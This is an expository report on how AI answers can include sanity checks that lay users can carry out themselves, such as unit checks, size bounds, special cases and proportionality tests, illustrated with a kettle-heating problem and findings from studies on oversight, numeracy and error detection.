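# Designing AI answers that people without expertise can check for themselves

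## What a sanity check is and why a non-expert can use one

A sanity check is a quick test that a correct answer must pass and that many wrong answers fail. Bookkeepers, physicists and programmers have long used such tests on their own work. A bookkeeper adds up a column a second way, a physicist checks that a length has come out in metres, and a programmer runs a program on an input whose output is already known. Each test checks one thing that must be true if the work is right, without repeating the work.

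Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give the idea a second use. They answer questions in law, medicine, engineering and mathematics for people who could not have produced the answers or reviewed them as a professional would. In this report, such a person is a *lay user*, and an answer's *justification* is everything the user sees in support of it, including explanation, worked steps and checks. A check that lay users can do alone would give them some grounds for rejecting a bad answer. It is an empirical question whether developers can train models to write such checks, and whether people who receive them catch more errors. Both questions start from the fact that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

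### The position of the lay user

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which non-specialists answered questions with help from a fallible model. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected the model to do better than an unaided non-specialist but still make frequent mistakes. Five participants answered specialised exam questions, and five answered questions about a story they had no time to read in full. They could question the model freely but had no straightforward way to be certain of any single decision, and the researchers used the answer key only for grading. With the model's help, participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. This shows that non-specialists can benefit from a model whose answers they can't easily verify, but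 the help came through open conversation, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of anything like a sanity check.

Outside an experiment, a lay user has no answer key. They can trust every answer, ignore every answer, or pay someone for a review, which costs less than the work itself but is still expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, specialists estimated that the average task took 404 minutes and spent 109 minutes assessing a model's version of it. The specialists could have done the task themselves, and a lay user would not produce the same review in the same time.

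### Why checking can take less than solving

Solving a problem often requires a search that checking the answer does not. A sudoku player tries digits and backtracks, but someone with the completed grid only has to look along the rows, columns and boxes (Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*). Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can test candidates can in principle also solve the problem, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between solving and verifying is therefore how much work the search takes, and whether a method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question of computer science.

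A program can sometimes output extra information that makes its answer easy to check. Computer scientists call a program that does this a certifying algorithm, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor. For 252 and 198, the program outputs 18. A reader can confirm by division that 18 divides both, but not that it is the largest number that does. So the program also outputs the integers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The reader needs only multiplication, division and subtraction, and doesn't have to know how the program found the numbers. A model that attaches a check to its answer would be doing a looser version of the same thing.

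Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei notes that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same problem in science, where AI systems produce papers and ideas more readily than they verify that these are novel or sound. *The Future of Facts* (2026) applies psychology's distinction between recognition and recall to language models. Recognising a name in a list is usually easier than recalling it, but a lay user who never knew the name can't do either.

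The most useful distinction for lay users comes from university mathematics teaching. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls a check *bounded* if it tests a candidate answer with little effort and without reconstructing it. A student who could not have produced a result can still substitute a claimed solution back into the equation, see that a probability lies between 0 and 1, try an extreme case, or look at the order of magnitude. Osano writes that the student can "confirm" the result this way, which is right for substitution but too strong for an order of magnitude. Other checks are unbounded. Deciding whether growth follows an exponential or a logistic law takes roughly the competence needed to do the modelling, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Osano argues from examples, not measurements, but the examples suggest that not every answer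 can be given an easy check, because the open-ended tasks for which people are most tempted to use AI mostly require unbounded ones.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between solving and checking in AI models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, wrote solutions to olympiad-level problems. Mathematically trained annotators graded 1,860 steps from 200 solutions and marked 58 percent correct. Each model then graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is weaker evidence of checking ability than it sounds, because a model that marked every step correct would get the same score on both measures without detecting any errors. The weaker models in the benchmark accepted nearly every step, and the ranking of models as verifiers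 roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues infer that verifying may require some solving ability. If that carries over to people, "read the solution and look for the mistake" is poor advice for lay users, who need a test that doesn't require the skill they lack.

### The parts of a check

Suppose someone asks a model how a country's law divides an estate of 90,000 euros, after debts and taxes, among a widow and two children. The model answers 45,000, 25,000 and 20,000. The user knows no inheritance law but can check whether the shares add up to 90,000.

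Even this small check has four parts. The *relation tested* is that the shares add up to the estate. The *knowledge needed* is arithmetic, plus the fact that the heirs divide the whole estate between them. The *action* is one addition. The *verdict* is a pass if the sum is 90,000 and a fail otherwise. Here it is a pass. The children's unequal shares may still seem odd to the user, which could prompt another check, but that one requires some knowledge of the law.

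Physics teachers train students in a similar routine. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, describe it as choosing something to examine (such as the units or an extreme case), examining it mathematically, and relating the result back to the physical situation. Learners struggle with the first step, often choosing cases that come out right and reveal nothing. A model could make that choice, leaving the user only to carry out the check and judge the result, which is much of the appeal of checks written by models.

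Hofmann and colleagues point out that evaluating any equation requires an expectation obtained independently of it. If the model supplies the relation, the working and the expected result, the user is only comparing two outputs of the same system. Part of the check therefore has to rest on what the user already knows or can observe. Checking units requires little knowledge beyond the units themselves, but checking size requires a familiar quantity for comparison, and checking an extreme case requires some sense of how the situation behaves.

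### Explanations, proofs and confidence statements

An explanation gives reasons why the answer should hold, for example that the widow takes half because the statute reserves half for a surviving spouse. But a wrong answer can come with equally fluent reasons. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path. The path is an explanation that also works as a check, because the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that led a system to call a film review positive gives the user no such test.

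Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. Only five clearly showed that an explanation made the person and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the outcomes were published, so this pattern is only suggestive. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared support tools directly and found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on its answers more and detect fewer of the wrong ones. Both findings concern explanations in general, not sanity checks specifically.

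A proof settles the question. The integers 4 and −5 rule out every answer except 18, whereas adding the heirs' shares rules out only answers that don't total 90,000. But a proof settles the question only for a reader who can follow it, and Osano notes, citing earlier research, that undergraduates may judge purported proofs by format and symbols instead of logic.

A confidence statement such as "90 percent sure" describes how often answers given with that confidence are right. Even when it is accurate, one in ten of those answers is wrong, and all ten carry the same figure. The statement does not test the answer, though it can help a user decide when to check.

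### Catch rate, false alarm rate and verification cost

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that a check or a user rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers rejected. (Completeness and soundness are the formal counterparts in work on training models against a checker.) Neither rate is useful alone. GPT-4.1's scores on individual steps in *Hard2Verify* work out to a false alarm rate of about 2 percent, but a catch rate of only about 14 percent. A check that rejected everything would catch every error, but it would also reject every correct answer.

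A catch rate also depends on which errors occur. Casting out nines, an old schoolroom trick for checking arithmetic, is an example. To check 47 × 38 = 1,786, add the digits of each number until one digit remains. 47 gives 2 and 38 gives 2, their product is 4, and 1,786 also gives 4, so the result passes. A wrong result picked at random would pass about one time in nine, for a catch rate near 89 percent. But reordering the digits of the result doesn't change their sum, so 1,768 passes too, and the catch rate for a clerk who only swaps digits is zero.

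Most sanity checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A correct answer has to pass, so a failure means the answer is wrong, provided the user carried out the check properly. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a pendulum, whose period is 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is the length of the string and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. One can check that the formula doesn't include the mass and that a longer string means a slower swing. Both checks would still pass with any other positive number in place of 2π. Similarly, shares worked out under the wrong country's law would still add up to 90,000 euros.

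What a pass does is lower the odds of an error. If a share *q* of a model's answers is wrong, and a check has catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, then among the answers that pass, the share still wrong is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c)+(1-q)(1-f)}.$$

If one answer in ten is wrong, and a check catches 60 percent of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.6) with no false alarms (*f* = 0), about 4.3 percent of the answers that pass are wrong. A *vacuous check* passes whether the answer is right or wrong, so *c* = *f* = 0 and the figure stays at 10 percent, although the user may well feel reassured.

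Every correct answer should in principle pass a sanity check, but users sometimes reject correct answers because they make an arithmetic mistake or expect the wrong result. For example, someone who forgot that taxes had already been taken out of an estate would reject a correct division because the shares add up to less than they expected. An answer can also be right when its justification is wrong. If an AI says a maze can be solved but draws a path that runs through a wall, the maze may still have a solution.

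*Verification cost* is the time, effort and knowledge a user needs to carry out a check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a small model to show why it matters so much. A worker searches a draft for an error that takes κ minutes to find on average. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes, and missing it costs *L* minutes later. If the draft was wrong with probability *q*, the chance that an error is still there and unfound after *V* minutes is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). Another minute of searching pays only while that chance, multiplied by (*L* − *R*)/κ, is greater than one. The sensible worker therefore stops when the chance has fallen to

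$$\frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

For κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *L* = 600, this is about 0.85 percent, whatever the model's error rate. As long as drafts contain enough errors to make checking worthwhile, a more accurate model shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, while halving κ halves that number.

This theory assumes a worker who knows the error rate and weighs the tradeoffs correctly, but real users often skip even quick checks. It also counts only minutes, which don't easily capture the knowledge a check requires. A user can't do even a two-second test without knowing the one fact it depends on.

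### The kettle

A problem from school physics is simple enough to try every kind of check on. How long does a 2 kW kettle take to heat 1.5 kg of water from 20 to 100 °C? The heat capacity of water, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, is 4,186 joules. Mass times heat capacity times temperature rise gives the energy required, and the kettle supplies 2,000 joules every second, so

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{mass} \times \text{heat capacity} \times \text{temperature rise}}{\text{power}} = \frac{1.5 \times 4{,}186 \times 80}{2{,}000} \approx 251 \text{ seconds},$$

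or a little over four minutes, if all the heat goes into the water.

Experimenters use *planted errors*, mistakes made on purpose, to see whether people notice them. Each of the four examples below adds one such error to the solution.

| Error | What goes wrong | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Multiplying by the power instead of dividing by it | 1,004,640,000 seconds |
| B | Entering 1,500 for the mass | 251,160 seconds |
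| C | Using a temperature rise of 100 instead of 80 | about 314 seconds |
| D | Using about 2,100 for the heat capacity, the value for ice | 126 seconds |

In each case, the arithmetic after the mistake is correct and the answer is labelled in seconds, so a lay user can't tell from the neat working that anything is wrong.

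## Checking the units and the size of an answer

Both sides of a valid equation have the same units. If the left-hand side is a time, the right-hand side must also be in a unit of time, such as seconds. If it comes out in kilograms, the equation is wrong whatever numbers go into it. Physicists call this principle *dimensional homogeneity* and call the check *dimensional analysis*.

To run the check on the kettle, leave out the numbers and cancel the units as if they were numbers. Mass is in kilograms (kg), heat capacity is in joules (J) per kilogram per degree, the temperature rise is in degrees, and power is in joules per second, also known as watts:

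$$\frac{\text{kg} \times \dfrac{\text{J}}{\text{kg} \cdot {}^{\circ}\text{C}} \times {}^{\circ}\text{C}}{\text{J}/\text{s}} = \frac{\text{J}}{\text{J}/\text{s}} = \text{s}$$

The kilograms and degrees cancel, which leaves joules divided by joules per second, which is seconds. Error A multiplies by the power instead of dividing by it, so it gives joules times joules per second. A user can tell, without knowing what a joule is, that the 1,004,640,000 in the wrong solution can't be a number of seconds, even with "seconds" written after it.

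### How hard the unit check is

Checking units is nearly mechanical. Of the six strategies Hofmann and colleagues compare for making sense of a physics equation, only dimensional analysis requires no choice, because an equation has only one set of units to compare. The others require the reader to choose, for example, which extreme case to try or which familiar quantity to compare with. A reader could cancel the units in the kettle example above without any experience of kettles.

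In the studies of physics students that Hofmann and colleagues review, students learn dimensional analysis early and reliably, feel confident using it, and respond well to teaching. When they make mistakes, it is usually because they can't remember the units, not because they misunderstand the logic. Estimating orders of magnitude is harder because students often don't know the approximate values to start from, and trying special or limiting cases takes sustained practice. Hofmann and colleagues also asked 31 physicists at one university to rate how much difficulty each of five strategies causes students, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dimensional analysis scored 0.30 and limiting cases 0.51, the only significant difference between any two of the strategies. This is a small survey of teachers' impressions, but its results agree with the studies of students.

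These were physics students, so lay users may find the check harder. However, a model can remove the students' main difficulty by writing the unit next to every quantity. The user then relies on the model to write the right units, but looking up the unit of heat capacity is easy, much easier than working out how to use it.

People may not make even an easy check unless prompted. In a well-known demonstration recounted by Hofmann and colleagues, researchers told primary school children that a captain had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the two numbers into an answer, although adding them gives the number of animals rather than an age. Physics students also rarely use checking strategies unprompted, though several studies found that they use them more after explicit teaching.

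### What the unit check misses

Checking the units doesn't catch a wrong or missing pure number, because pure numbers have no units. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of 4π. The intensity of light at a distance *r* from a lamp of power *P* is *P*/(4π*r*²), in watts per square metre. Someone who forgets the 4π still gets watts per square metre, but the result is more than twelve times too large. Similarly, an extra factor of 2 in the kettle formula would double the time and still give seconds.

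Wrong values also pass the unit check if they have the right units. Error C uses a temperature rise of 100 degrees instead of 80. Error D uses the heat capacity of ice, which has the same units as the heat capacity of water. The check tests what the solution multiplies, divides and adds, but provides very little information about whether the values are right.

Error B, which enters 1,500 for the mass, shows why it matters how the user carries out the check. A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as mass or time, while a *unit* is a standard for measuring it, such as the gram or the second. Grams and kilograms are both units of mass, so a user who only asks whether each quantity is of the right kind will pass error B. Writing out the actual units gives a different result:

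$$\frac{\text{g} \times \dfrac{\text{J}}{\text{kg} \cdot {}^{\circ}\text{C}} \times {}^{\circ}\text{C}}{\text{J}/\text{s}} = \frac{\text{g}}{\text{kg}} \times \text{s}$$

The grams don't cancel against the kilograms, so the answer isn't in seconds yet. The reader can use the leftover units to fix it. A gram is a thousandth of a kilogram, so dividing 251,160 by 1,000 gives the correct 251 seconds.

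This check works only if the solution gives the mass as "1,500 g". If it gives "1,500 kg", the units still cancel and the check passes, so the user has to notice that the mass in the question was 1.5 kg. If it gives just "1,500", there are no units to cancel. To let users check units, a model therefore has to include them in every line of the working, not just after the final number.

### Units in questions about money

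The same check works on household finances, where the units are more familiar. Suppose someone takes home 30,000 euros a year and asks a model how much would be left after paying rent of 1,100 euros a month. The model subtracts 1,100 from 30,000 and answers 28,900 euros. But the income is in euros per year and the rent is in euros per month, and quantities can only be added or subtracted if their units match. Twelve months' rent is 13,200 euros, so the right answer is 16,800 euros a year.

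Suppose someone has 9,000 euros in savings, spends 1,500 euros a month and wants to know how long the money will last. As in the kettle problem, the solution is to divide an amount by a rate. Dividing euros by euros per month gives months, so the answer is six months. Multiplying instead would give "square euros per month", which a reader can see is not a length of time.

Checking the units also misses the same kinds of error. If the 30,000 euros were the person's salary before tax, the units would still agree, because pay before tax and pay after tax are both in euros per year.

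### Estimates, anchors and bounds

The size of an answer can reveal some errors that the unit check misses. An *order-of-magnitude estimate* is a rough calculation that aims to get within about a factor of ten. An *anchor* is a familiar quantity that someone can compare a result with. For the kettle, the anchor is the time that any kettle the user has owned took to boil. Error B's answer of 251,160 seconds is about 70 hours and Error A's is about 32 years, so anyone who has used a kettle can tell that both are far too long.

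A user with an anchor doesn't need the formula. They could also redo the calculation roughly, as 1.5 × 4,000 × 80 ÷ 2,000 = 240 seconds, which would expose error B as well. But they would have to know what to multiply and divide, and if they copy that from the model's solution, their estimate will repeat any mistake in the method.

When the user has no direct experience of the quantity, they can sometimes build an estimate from upper and lower bounds. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that melting all glaciers would raise the sea level by around 80 metres. Suppose someone knows only that the average depth of the sea is between 1,000 and 15,000 metres. A good middle value is the geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together, because it is the same factor away from each. Here it is about 4,000 metres. If roughly 1 percent of the Earth's water is ice,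 melting it would add about 1 percent to the depth, or 40 metres. That is the same order of magnitude as 80 metres, so the claim passes the check.

One percent of the lower bound, 1,000 metres, is 10 metres, and one percent of the upper bound, 15,000 metres, is 150 metres, so any claim between 10 and 150 metres would have passed. The check would have ruled out a claim of 800 metres, but readers couldn't use it to decide between 40 and 80.

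### Where a bound comes from

A bound has to come from a source other than the calculation it tests. Suppose a model makes error B and adds a range calculated with the same formula for masses between 1,400 and 1,600. The range runs from about 234,000 to 268,000 seconds, and the wrong answer of 251,160 is near the middle. This check is useless because the bounds contain the same mistake.

Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which the check is more independent. From the Sun's power and distance, they calculate that sunlight reaches the Earth with about 1,400 watts per square metre, roughly the power of a toaster. The atmosphere removes about a quarter of this, leaving about 1,000 watts per square metre near the ground. A two-square-metre solar panel that converts a fifth of the light should therefore produce around 400 watts, and commercial panels do have ratings of about 400 watts. Manufacturers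 don't derive those ratings from astronomy, so the agreement is some evidence that the calculation is right. A lay user could look up the rating without following the astronomy.

Some bounds follow from what a quantity means. Income tax can't normally exceed income, and the number of voters in a town can't exceed the number of residents. Users who apply such a bound correctly will never reject a correct answer. Bounds based on experience are often tighter but less reliable. Someone who only boils single cups may expect a kettle to take under two minutes and reject the correct answer of 251 seconds for a litre and a half.

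### How wide a bound can be

The width of a bound determines which errors it can catch. Someone who knows only that a kettle takes between 1 and 20 minutes will accept any answer from about a quarter of the correct time to nearly five times the correct time. Someone who knows almost nothing about kettles, and allows anything from a second to a week, will miss much larger errors. The table shows the results for the four planted errors.

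| Error | Answer | Multiple of the correct answer | Units written out | Bound of 1 to 20 minutes | Bound of 1 second to 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 years | 4,000,000 | caught | caught | caught |
| B | 70 hours | 1,000 | caught if the mass is in grams | caught | missed |
| C | 314 seconds | 1.25 | missed | missed | missed |
| D | 126 seconds | 0.5 | missed | missed | missed |

A size check can't be more precise than the match between the calculation and the thing the user compares it with, and for everyday comparisons that match is loose. Tightening the bound to three to five minutes would catch C and D as well, since 126 seconds is too short and 314 too long. But the formula assumes that all the heat goes into the water, and real kettles lose some. A kettle that loses a fifth of its heat takes 251 ÷ 0.8 = 314 seconds, the same answer that error C gives. A user who timed this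 kettle and allowed 10 percent either way would reject the correct solution and accept the wrong one.

### Large numbers

A size check also fails if the user can't tell that a number is too large, and many adults have trouble with this once numbers reach the millions. The psychologist David Landy and his colleagues gave adults a line with one thousand at the left end and one billion at the right, and asked them to mark where other numbers belong. One million belongs almost at the left end, a thousandth of the way along. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40 percent of the participants consistently placed numbers too far to the right, putting one million nearly halfway.

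Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* describes the same research and reports that about 35 percent of people treat "million", "billion" and "trillion" as evenly spaced steps. These people compare 2 million with 800 million quite well, but many treat 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing out the zeros doesn't help. The samples were fairly small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

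Guay and colleagues tested whether a ten-minute exercise could correct this. They gave students a five-foot string, told them that a billion bacteria would fit along it, and asked them to shade the part that a million would cover. The students shaded nearly 10 percent of the string on average, about a hundred times too much, and then learned the right answer by folding it. In a trial with 52 undergraduates, both the students who did the exercise and those who didn't got better at placing numbers on a line, perhaps because attempting the task was itself practice. But only the students who did the exercise changed their judgment of real budget cuts. They rated the cuts' impact about three quarters of a standard deviation lower, and the change was still there eight weeks later. The study was small and tested political judgments, not error detection, but it suggests that people who can place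 a number on a line don't necessarily use that knowledge when reading about a budget.

A model can avoid much of the problem by choosing units that keep the number small. Few people have a sense of how long 1,004,640,000 seconds is. Nautilus quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz's comparison that a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion seconds almost 32 years, and says that he found people grasped it at once. In the kettle example, converting the answer to years makes the mistake obvious.

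### Comparison sentences

The most direct evidence that lay readers can use size checks comes from research on news articles. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) studied short sentences that restate a number in more familiar terms. For example, one adds that the almost 300 million firearms Americans own amount to about one for every person in the United States. In three randomized online experiments with more than 3,200 participants, such sentences led to what the researchers describe as substantial improvements in people's ability to remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they hadn't, and detect altered numbers.

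The firearms example also shows the limits of the method. If the article said 3 billion, many readers would be suspicious, because that is ten firearms per person. But 150 million would be one for every two people, which sounds just as reasonable as the true figure. The comparison helps readers catch large errors but not smaller ones, because they have only a vague idea of how many guns people own.

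A later paper, *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018), tested which comparisons best convey the areas and populations of countries, and found benefits that lasted up to six weeks. Microsoft, where Goldstein and Hofman worked, summarises the finding as a preference for familiar places and simple multiples, even when they are somewhat less accurate. For example, Americans understand the area of Pakistan better as twice California than as five times Georgia, although the second is more accurate. Readers in other countries would presumably need comparisons with places they know.

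The evidence that familiar comparisons help readers is mixed. Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies*, built tools that automatically compare a weight or volume with a familiar object. Later researchers summarise the results differently. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, say that the comparisons improved readers' comprehension. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, say that readers found the tools helpful but didn't reliably make better estimates, possibly because the comparisons took effort to interpret. A developer who only asked users whether they liked a check could easily miss that their estimates hadn't improved.

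A comparison can also make a number easier to picture without helping readers check it. Cao and colleagues generated comparisons in three ways, including for a report that the Cincinnati Reds baseball team spent 100 million dollars on salaries. A fixed rule gave "about $0.30 per person in the United States". Suggestions from online workers gave the cost of an expensive private jet. A system that took the topic into account gave about 4 percent of the salaries of all American baseball teams. Only the last helps much with checking the number. The major leagues have 30 teams, so an average team would pay about 3.3 percent of the total, which makes 4 percent plausible. A misprint of 1 billion dollars would have given 40 percent, which can't be right for an ordinary team. The same misprint would have given 3 dollars per person, and few readers would know whether that was too high.

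Cao and colleagues asked participants to act as editors and pick the comparisons that made an article more readable, and the fixed rule did about as well as the system that used context. They didn't test error detection, so the comparison that people prefer to read may not be the one that would help them catch a mistake. The system that used context also drew on more than ten thousand reference quantities from Wikipedia, some as obscure as the budget of a school district in Dufur, Oregon, and they had to use web traffic to identify the ones that readers might know. A language model writing a check would also have to choose a reference quantity that is both relevant and familiar.

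### Round numbers

To compare an answer with an anchor, the user has to keep the answer in mind, and rounding makes this easier. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,300 people short news excerpts containing six numbers, either in full or rounded to one leading digit, so that some read 41,282 and others 40,000. When people later recalled the numbers, a response counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the precise value, even for those who had seen only the rounded one. People who had seen the rounded numbers were more than 20 percentage points more likely to be correct.

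The experiment suggests that a model should write "about four minutes" in a size check and keep 251.16 seconds for the working, although it measured memory and estimation rather than checking. Precise figures may also seem more authoritative than they should. Nguyen and colleagues write that surveyors who measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded it.

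### Which wrong numbers people notice

Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, measured how well people and language models spot wrong numbers in text. They took 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, financial tweets and other sources, and made a second version of each with one number changed. They added to the number, subtracted from it, multiplied it, or replaced it with one from another passage. Readers saw one version of a passage and had to say, without searching the internet, whether a particular number in it was wrong.

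People were right 78.3 percent of the time on a random sample of 600 passages, and GPT-4 was right 73.8 percent of the time on the full set of 10,000. People caught about 64 percent of the wrong numbers and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the correct ones. GPT-4 caught more of the wrong numbers, about 74 percent, but also flagged about 26 percent of the correct ones. If one number in ten were wrong, about half of the numbers people flagged would actually be wrong, compared with about a quarter of those GPT-4 flagged. The model dates from January 2024, so its figures are out of date, but the human figures remain useful.

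The people in the study were good at catching large changes, such as multiplication by 100 or 1,000, and changes that produced an impossible kind of number, such as half a person or a negative height. They were poor at catching changes of 1 or 10, or multiplication by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. The kettle example would lead us to expect this pattern, since error B multiplies the answer by 1,000, while error D halves it and error C increases it by a quarter.

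These readers were graduate students and researchers in language processing, so lay users might do worse. How well they did depended on what they knew. They beat GPT-4 on papers from their own field but did badly on financial tweets, where they judged about half of the altered numbers they examined impossible to detect. Users who don't know any figures to compare an answer with must rely on those the model supplies, so their size check is only as reliable as those figures.

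Sakamoto and colleagues also pointed readers to the number to check, which makes the task easier than ordinary reading. Appelman's *Numbers in News Articles* reports an experiment with 300 people in which several struggled to recall or recognise mathematical errors in the articles they had read, and some thought they had seen errors that weren't there. Readers who believed they had noticed an error rated the article and its source lower, whether or not the error was real, so false alarms can make a correct answer less credible.

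Even people with the skill to find an error may not look for it unless the result surprises them. In an experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025), applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation did a programming task in which a simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result, assigned at random. They were almost 20 percent more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. An answer of 70 hours for a kettle gives the user a reason to start checking, but an answer of 314 seconds doesn't, so an error like C can pass the size check and also make the user less likely to try another check.

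## Trying simple cases and putting the answer back into the question

Error C in the kettle example, which uses a temperature rise of 100 degrees instead of 80, passes the unit check and usually the size check. A reader can expose it by changing the question so that the water starts at 100 °C. The water then needs no heating, so the time should be zero. The correct formula gives zero because the temperature rise is zero, but the wrong solution still gives 314 seconds because it uses the final temperature instead of the rise.

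A *special case* is an input value for which the user already knows the right result. To test a solution, the user chooses a special case, computes what the solution gives for it, and compares that with the known result. Here the user substitutes a starting temperature of 100 °C, and can judge the result knowing only that water already at 100 °C doesn't need heating to reach 100 °C.

The check has to use the same method as the original answer. If a model solves the new case from scratch, it may subtract the temperatures correctly this time, get zero and report a pass, even though the original answer of 314 seconds is still wrong. If the working shows only "100", the user can't tell whether that number should change with the starting temperature. Labeling each number with what it stands for shows the user where a new value goes.

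A *limiting case* is what an answer approaches as an input grows very large or shrinks to zero. As a kettle becomes more powerful, the heating time should approach zero, but Error A multiplies by the power, so its answer grows without limit. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of case by whether the input can take the value. A user can substitute a starting temperature of 100 °C but can only approach infinite power.

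Extreme inputs can also make a correct solution look wrong. For a 1-watt kettle, the correct formula gives 502,320 seconds, or almost six days. A real 1-watt kettle would never boil, because long before then it would be losing heat to the room as fast as it gained it. The formula assumes that all the heat goes into the water, which is roughly true at 2,000 watts but far from true at 1 watt. Someone who tested the formula at 1 watt would therefore reject a solution that works for the kettle in the question.

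### Proportionality tests

A user who doesn't know any exact result may still know how two results should compare. Twice as much water should take twice as long to heat, and twice the power should halve the time. Error A fails the power test, since doubling the power doubles its answer. Water that starts at 60 °C needs half the temperature rise of water that starts at 20 °C, so it should take half as long. Error C fails this test because its answer stays at 314 seconds.

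Of the strategies that Hofmann and colleagues compare, this one offers the most opportunities for checking, because a reader can examine how each quantity in an equation depends on the others. But people tend to expect proportionality even where there is none. At twice the distance from a lamp, the light is a quarter as strong, because the same power spreads over four times the area. A reader who expected half would reject the correct formula, so a model that offers such a test should also explain why doubling the quantity has the effect it does.

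Software engineers call this idea *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester runs the program once, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and runs it again. For example, a route planner might give 412 kilometres as the shortest drive between two towns. The tester can't confirm that figure, but knows that adding a compulsory stop can't make the shortest drive shorter. If the planner gives 398 kilometres with the stop added, at least one figure is wrong.

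A conventional program runs the same code both times, but a language model may solve the second question differently. Suppose a model makes error C for 1.5 kg of water and answers 314 seconds. The user then asks about 3 kg. If the model gets this one right, it answers 502 seconds, which isn't twice 314, so the user knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. If the model repeats the mistake, it answers 628 seconds and passes the check. Asking twice is therefore better at catching occasional slips than a misunderstanding that affects every answer.

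### A case that takes some physics

The kettle cases draw on everyday experience, but others require some knowledge of the subject. Hofmann and colleagues use the formula for an object sliding down a slope:

$$a = g(\sin\alpha - \mu\cos\alpha).$$

Here *a* is the object's acceleration, α is the angle of the slope, μ measures the friction between the surfaces, and *g* is the acceleration of a freely falling object, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 90°, sin α is 1 and cos α is 0, so the friction term disappears and *a* = *g*. This is right because a 90° slope is a wall. Nothing presses the object against it, so there is no friction and the object falls freely.

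A user doing this check alone would have to know the sine and cosine of 90° and what *g* means. A model could handle the math and write, "According to the formula, an object on a vertical slope would fall like a dropped stone." Most people can judge whether that is right.

A special case tests only the terms that aren't zero in it. Suppose the model had written a plus sign before the friction term. At 90° that term is zero, so the wrong formula passes. Level ground, where α is 0, would catch the error, because the wrong formula gives an acceleration of +μ*g*, which means that friction makes a sliding block speed up. The correct formula gives −μ*g*, so the block slows down. But a user who imagines a block at rest expects an acceleration of zero and may reject the correct formula, which applies only to a block that is already sliding.

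### Choosing an informative case

The slope formula also gives a number at 27°, but nobody knows in advance what it should be. Hofmann and colleagues use this as an example of a case that tests nothing, since only a measurement could show whether the result was right. Other cases have a known result but are weak tests. As gravity approaches infinity, so does the top speed of an object falling through air, which is plausible but is little evidence that the formula is right. Similarly, doubling the water in the kettle would not expose error C, because the time doubles from 314 seconds to 628, as expected, and the test passes.

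There is no fixed procedure for finding a good case. White and Sikorski, in *Student Learning and Limiting Case Analysis*, call the practice "game-like" and argue that this makes it better training for problem solving than checking units. The lack of a procedure also makes the practice hard for beginners. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed eleven introductory physics students, including six whose homework instructions had suggested checking special cases. None did so in the interviews. Lenz and Gire report in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis* that one interview problem was included specifically to encourage the strategy, and that nine of the students later did not remember the strategy.

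Students may not take "check this" to mean a quick test. In *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions*, Thompson and Akinyemi collected 214 written responses from students asked how they would check a given expression. Most proposed deriving it again or comparing it with another source, such as a classmate or an authority. A lay user can't derive the expression, and to compare it they would have to find someone else who knows the answer.

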